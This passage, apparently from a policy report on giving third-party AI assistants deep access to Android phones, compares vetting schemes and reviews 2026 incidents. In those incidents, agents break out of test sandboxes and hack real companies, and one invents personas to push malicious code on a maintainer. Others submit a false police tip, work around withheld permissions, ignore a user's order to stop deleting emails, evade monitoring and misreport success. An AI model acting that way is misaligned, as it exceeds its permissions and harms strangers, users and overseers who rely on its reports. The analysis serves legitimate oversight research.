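BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme connected to the Better Business Bureau, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though that number is too small to prove much. Its examiners studied applicants in detail, and a backlog built up. The scheme reported just 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

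The Android scheme should suffer less from adverse selection, because every serious assistant company wants the restricted features and so has a reason to apply. TRUSTe's other weaknesses could easily recur, especially if certifiers rely on developers' descriptions of their own procedures.

### Open banking

The EU's second Payment Services Directive already requires banks to let licensed third parties, including rivals, read a customer's account or start payments from it if the customer agrees. National regulators issue the licences after examining a company's management, security arrangements and insurance. A bank can refuse access only if it has evidence of a risk of unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it must report the refusal to the regulator.

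The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before. Fraudulent credit transfers made up €2.5 billion of that, or about 0.001% of the value of all credit transfers. These totals don't separate payments started by licensed third parties from those that customers made in their own bank's app, so they can't show whether giving third parties access increased fraud.

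That comparison is available for the UK, whose system grew out of the same EU rules. According to FF News' *Open Banking Fraud Remains Significantly Lower Than Industry Average*, fraud affected 0.013% of open banking payments in the first half of 2025, against an industry average of 0.045%. The gap was much smaller by value, with fraud making up 0.020% of the money paid through open banking and 0.027% across the industry. The average fraudulent open banking payment was therefore about one and a half times the size of the average open banking payment, while across the industry fraudulent payments were well below average size.

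The figures come from Open Banking Limited, which exists to run the British scheme, and people may use open banking for safer payments, such as tax bills. Even so, the figures are evidence against the assumption that giving outsiders regulated access must lead to more fraud.

This may be partly because a licensed company doesn't control the whole payment. The bank normally confirms the customer's identity itself, using two independent proofs such as her phone and fingerprint. A confirmation box that Android draws and the assistant cannot alter gives the same protection. This protection works less well when a scammer has persuaded the customer to pay. The EBA and ECB found that such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers, and that customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud.

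Banks have also used their control over access to hinder rivals. In 2020 the European Banking Authority published an opinion on the obstacles facing licensed companies, including unnecessary registration steps and repeated identity checks. A neutral body had already approved these companies, but the banks still controlled how convenient their access was. Google will have similar control even if an outside certifier approves Tern.

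### Registering every Android developer

Android developer verification, Google's newest vetting scheme, checks who made an app, while other controls cover how apps behave. Developers must prove their identity to Google and register their apps, or users cannot install those apps in the normal way. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google will start extending it to every country in January 2027, beginning with seven app distributors and adding all other sources over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installs.

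The scheme aims to stop banned developers from returning under new names, which would have helped against the repeated versions of ExpensiveWall. It has been running for only two months, and Google has published no results on whether it reduces malware. Google says the same approach has worked well on Play. But the SlopAds apps were on Play when it was already checking developers' identities, so verification evidently leaves many harmful apps for other safeguards to catch.

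Critics mainly object to Google running the register. The campaign Keep Android Open lists Google's requirements, including a fee, acceptance of its terms, government identification and evidence of the developer's private signing key. FSFE adds that developers who work against authoritarian governments could face surveillance or retaliation if they have to identify themselves to a private company.

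F-Droid, a store with about 5,000 open-source apps, calls Google's plan to verify Android developers an "existential" threat (daily.dev, *F-Droid says Google’s Android developer verification plan is an ‘existential’ threat*). Google's register links each app to a single cryptographic signature, but F-Droid often builds and signs its own copy of an app, so its signature differs from the original developer's.

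Google has made concessions. It now offers students and hobbyists an account without a fee or identity check to share apps with up to 50 devices, and has published a guide for open-source stores. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps from a computer or through an "advanced flow" on the phone. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, notes that this flow is deliberately inconvenient, and Bonggolto (2026), in *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*, reports a 24-hour wait. Keep Android Open therefore overstates the effect when it says the update "irrevocably blocks" people from running the software they choose, although an app that takes a day to install will lose most of its potential users.

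By August 2027, the register may at least require the maker of an uncertified assistant that uses the open features to be identifiable, which would make it harder for an anonymous company to receive the live screen feed. The 24-hour wait is also an existing model for the certification opt-out, and data from the four countries could show whether it works.

### What carries over to agents

SlopAds is the nearest precedent for an assistant that changes after it has been examined. The apps contained no malware in the strict sense when the developers submitted them, according to heise online's *Clever advertising scam with Android apps busted after all*. After installation, they downloaded an encrypted configuration that told them which fraudulent websites to load and where to fetch further code. HUMAN found that the apps committed fraud only under certain conditions, so a reviewer who did not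 reproduce those conditions would have seen an ordinary app.

SlopAds had to bring new instructions and code onto the phone, where researchers eventually found them. An assistant's developer can change the assistant's behaviour more easily, by replacing a model on its own servers. Google rechecks its store by scanning apps again, and if Tern's maker made such a change, a new scan of the app would not detect it.

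However, Android can observe much of what an assistant does with the restricted features, because the assistant can press a button or run another app's function only through the operating system. If Tern began opening banking apps at night, the system could detect the change without any information about the model. It would be much harder to detect Tern copying chats from the screen feed, since a harmless assistant also reads the screen and sends data to its servers.

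These schemes are also much better evidence about malicious developers than about prompt injection, because their reviewers looked for bad code, false identities or poor business practices. The Cyberhaven attack is the closest to prompt injection, but the attackers had to deceive an employee and upload a new version of the product. A prompt injection against Tern would require neither step.

The app-store comparison suggests that certifiers would catch fewer malicious assistants than the 95% assumed in the earlier worked example. A catch rate of 80%, which the example gave to the more lenient certifier, would reduce the share of malicious assistants nearly fivefold, roughly the difference between Google Play and other stores in 2019. Certifiers may do better because they will have far fewer products to examine. Google Play rejected an average of about 4,800 apps a day in 2025, whereas a certifier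 might see only a few assistants a week and could spend days on each.

They would also have to repeat the work more often than Gmail's assessors do, because a yearly check is too infrequent for an assistant whose maker replaces its model every month.

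## Incidents, and cases where access was refused

The vetting schemes above mostly screen for dishonest developers, but in the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents from reputable companies did things nobody had asked them to do. Nearly all of these incidents happened in tests, several of which ran with weakened safeguards. Reliable accounts of harm from assistants in ordinary use are much rarer.

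### Hacking tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and left out the filters its products use to block dangerous activity. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they gained it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) attributes the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

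According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models. Its automated monitoring had flagged the attack, and the company used AI to reconstruct what happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's security team separately noticed unusual activity and later found that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

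Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An assistant on a phone could be harder to identify from outside, because it acts through its user's accounts. If the assistant Tern booked a table for eighty, the restaurant would see a booking from its user, Ines.

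The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

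Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some correctly prepared runs too.

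In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the team stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm as a result, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

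AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and they used it to contact strangers. Ines could make a similar mistake by letting Tern send messages to arrange a dinner, because the same permission would let it write to her employer. AISI is now taking the least-privilege approach by building finer controls on what its agents can reach.

Anthropic's hacking tests reached real targets by accident. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The tests also ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic builds into released products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first found Claude had broken into three companies, two of which hadn't noticed. A wider search later found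 a fourth case.

The false briefing explains some of this behaviour. SecurityWeek reports that in the fourth case, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an outsider. The briefing is a weaker explanation for Mythos 5, which still attacked after Anthropic edited the record of its case to make it clearer that this was not a simulation. Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyber attack.

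### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that are closer to what a phone assistant does. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages, and used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the hacking tests.

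One of these cases involved the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was not forwarded to the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that they learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

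The accounts of this case don't mention weakened safeguards, so it is harder to dismiss than the hacking tests. A spam filter caught the tip, but it might not catch a plausible restaurant booking or a message from Ines's own account.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Suppose Ines denies Tern access to her stored messages but allows screen automation. Tern could undermine her refusal by opening the messaging app and reading them there, without breaking any technical rule. A certifier could test for this by withholding one permission and checking whether the assistant stops. Bologa proposes a similar test, in which an assistant has to rearrange a meeting after the user has revoked its calendar access.

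Anthropic has stopped giving Claude live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A certifier that tests Tern on live services could likewise harm strangers. If it uses simulated services instead, the results may be misleading, because models sometimes behave differently in tests than in real use.

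Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared at OpenAI how agents respond in tests and in real use when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its performance, and giving it a false purpose made its performance worse. Incidents in tests may therefore overstate the danger in ordinary use, at least for decisions of this kind.

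### Harm from agents on people's own devices

The ChatGPT emails and the Instinct assistant that kept reading inboxes, both described earlier, are reports of harm in or near ordinary use, while SafeBreach's attacks on Gemini were only demonstrations. The clearest examples of what broad access can do on a person's own device involve OpenClaw, a free AI agent that users run on a computer and can connect to their email, files and messaging apps.

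In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. It started deleting emails in bulk and continued after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer and stopped it there. By her account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of their conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process.

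Yue understood the technology better than most users and had explicitly withheld her consent. But her rule existed only as text the model had to retain. If the email service or the operating system had required her approval before each bulk deletion, the agent could have lost the rule without deleting anything.

OpenClaw users can also install add-ons called skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people write. Early in 2026, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public skill library, and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. Most were designed to get users to install software that steals passwords. Koi did not count how many people were harmed.

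If Tern offered add-ons, a certificate for Tern alone would leave a similar gap. Its maker could pass the assessment in May and open an add-on library in June. Each add-on could then instruct Tern to use the access Ines had already granted.

The gates planned for Android would have affected these cases very differently.

| Case | Certification | Consent | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No effect, because OpenAI was testing the models internally | No effect, because nobody asked Hugging Face | Hugging Face had granted no access, and the models broke in |
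| AISI's 19 actions | No effect, because these versions were not on sale | A narrower permission would probably have prevented most of them | A maintainer rejected the malicious code |
| False police tip | Might have caught it, if the certifier tested how the assistant handles forms | Would probably have stopped it, if a person had to approve the form | The tip was marked as spam |
| Deleted emails | Might have caught it, if the test used a very full inbox | Failed, because the model itself had to remember the rule | The email service could have limited bulk deletion |
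| Malicious skills | Would have helped only if it covered add-ons | Little help, because users chose to install them | The library could have rejected them |

### The Chinese apps that refuse Doubao

Incidents show what can happen when an agent has access, and refusals show what people keep and lose when it doesn't. Refusals are a natural experiment, a comparison that researchers did not arrange. The largest is in China, where many apps have refused to let an assistant operate them.

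On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a phone with a preview of ByteDance's Doubao assistant. Doubao could read the screen and tap through other apps, for instance to order a milk tea, and left the user to confirm the payment. From the next day, some people who used it with the messaging app WeChat were logged out. According to Fu (2026) in *突发！豆包想操纵手机* ("Breaking: Doubao wants to control phones"), a Chinese business column, Doubao stopped operating WeChat on 3 December, and two days later ByteDance announced limits on the assistant's use in finance apps and games.

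Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no specific action and that the assistant may have triggered existing security controls. Controls designed to catch stolen accounts could plausibly flag an agent tapping through an app, because its activity can look like a criminal's script.

ByteDance launched a consumer version on 14 September 2026 and still labels the phone-operation function a beta, according to Ma (2026), in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*. It also introduced a protocol that lets developers refuse automation for a whole app, a page or a particular action. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, notes that the apps' resistance has continued.

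When the 30-day consultation on the protocol ended in October, 151 apps had refused access, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant*, though Fu counts 155. They include WeChat, the payment app Alipay, the shopping app Taobao, several banks and the three largest telecom operators. ByteDance updates the list weekly, and developers can still add their apps. Doubao says it will not operate apps that have refused, but it is gradually extending automation to others, apparently treating developers' silence as consent.

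The list doesn't include the apps' reasons for refusing, but Lü (2026) suggests several in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* ("151 apps refuse the Doubao phone assistant"). Social apps hold private messages, shops and banks have to prevent mistaken or fraudulent payments, and games have to prevent cheating. But DeepSeek and Kimi, which are AI assistants themselves, also refused, and Lü attributes this partly to competition.

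The pattern of refusals suggests that companies had more than one reason for refusing. Four companies and their affiliates account for 113 of the 151 apps (75%), and Tencent alone accounts for 65. Tencent's list includes a music app and a document editor as well as WeChat. A company worried only about payments could have used the protocol to block the payment page and left the rest open. Tencent is also building its own way for agents to use WeChat. Since June 2026 it has let developers of the small programs inside WeChat open their services to AI, and it is working with phone makers such as Honor to let their assistants call some WeChat functions.

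Users can still open all of these apps by hand, but they have lost automation in the ones they use most. Some may also have lost manual access to a game. In late September, owners of the new Doubao phone reported that Honor of Kings had forcibly logged them out when they signed in. ByteDance said its assistant had not performed any operations on Tencent's game systems. The cause is unconfirmed, but if a security control reacted to the phone itself, it shut out people who were playing by hand.

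The Commission's description of screen automation includes no such veto for apps. The Chinese experience suggests that large platforms would use a veto widely, and that it would protect their business as well as their users' messages and money. That experience doesn't show how much harm the refusals prevented. Measuring this would require comparing losses in similar apps that allow Doubao and apps that refuse it, and no such figures have appeared.

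### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon went to court to keep out a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI company, that buys things on Amazon for users. The public dispute began in November 2025, according to Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. A US district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while a case continues, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August 2026.

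The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim under computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

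Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, so Perplexity may shop on Amazon for its users, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only the temporary ban and did not decide the lawsuit.

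Amazon has a real interest in protecting its customers' accounts, which hold addresses and payment details. It also sells advertising in its search results, and an agent that goes straight to a product gives it fewer chances to show those adverts. A ban would have served both interests. Customers could still have shopped on Amazon, but they could not have chosen another company's agent to do it for them.

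If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a shop or a bank would find it harder to treat a user's assistant as an intruder. The user might also find it harder to disown what the assistant did, since a customer who argues that she, and not the agent's maker, was using the site would have some trouble denying that she placed the order. The ruling doesn't bind European courts, and because it concerns hacking law, it doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistake.

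### Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI

MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* reported in July 2026 that Apple would withhold its new assistant, Siri AI, from the EU when iOS 27 launched. If Siri AI has no deep access to European iPhones, rivals can't use the DMA to demand the same access.

Apple says EU regulators accepted none of its proposals, including the trusted OS agent described earlier. The Commission says Apple could not develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and instead asked for a blanket exemption, which it didn't get. As of July, neither side had conceded.

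The decision protects iPhone owners in the EU from mistakes Siri AI might make and from rival assistants with similar access, but they lose Siri AI. Apple keeps its rivals out and puts pressure on the Commission, though it gives up a selling point for its phones in a large market. This loss makes its stated fears somewhat more credible, although opening the iPhone to rivals would also have been expensive.

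Google launched Gemini on Android first and is dealing with the DMA's interoperability duty afterwards, so Android users in the EU can have an assistant with deep access that iPhone users there can't get. Comparing fraud and data leaks in the two groups before and after each launch could help measure the risk such an assistant adds. The comparison would need care, because iPhone and Android owners differ in other ways and many people never use their phone's assistant.

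### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible, but estimating how common it is also requires the number of tasks the assistant carried out and the share of failures that users report. Suppose users report ten cases in which an assistant sent something it shouldn't have. If those are all the cases, the failure rate is one in 1,000 over 10,000 tasks, or one in a million over ten million tasks. If users report only one case in 100, the true rate is 100 times higher in both examples. For consumer assistants, neither number is public.

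Many failures are also hard to notice. Two of the three companies in Anthropic's first disclosure missed a break-in, and the Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. Ines has no security team, so she would probably never find out if Tern copied a chat to the wrong place, but she would notice a booking for eighty guests. Public reports are therefore likely to undercount leaks relative to more visible mistakes.

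Anthropic's wider review of 481 million transcripts found four cases, or about one in 120 million. That ratio isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, because few of those transcripts can have put a model in a comparable situation. The first review had missed one of the four cases, so a later review might find more.

The company responsible usually writes the first detailed account of an incident. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called on OpenAI to share "far more details". OpenAI has since brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models behaved, and AISI also plans an independent review by METR. Companies that disclose more can look more dangerous than those that say nothing,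 so the number of published incidents is a poor way to compare them.

Public databases also reflect press attention. The AI Incident Database lists 16 published reports about Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company and four about AISI's incident. These counts don't measure how severe each event was or how often people used the system safely.

Mandatory reporting might not fill the gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, would require reports only of extreme events outside structured testing, such as those causing ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The bill would exclude the hacking tests described above, and if an assistant emptied one user's bank account, the loss would be far below the damage threshold.

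Random samples of real use are more informative. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. About 2% included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% included severe cases of misrepresenting success, such as claiming to have converted a set of tests after deleting one. Programming differs from phone tasks such as arranging a dinner, and people who share their sessions may not be typical, but the study can at least give rates because the total number of sessions is known.

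Google could publish a similar count for Android's restricted features, since an assistant's use of them passes through the operating system. The count could show how many tasks each certified assistant attempts and how many its users cancel or reverse. Collecting it would give Google detailed figures on its rivals' business, and it would not include leaks that nobody noticed.
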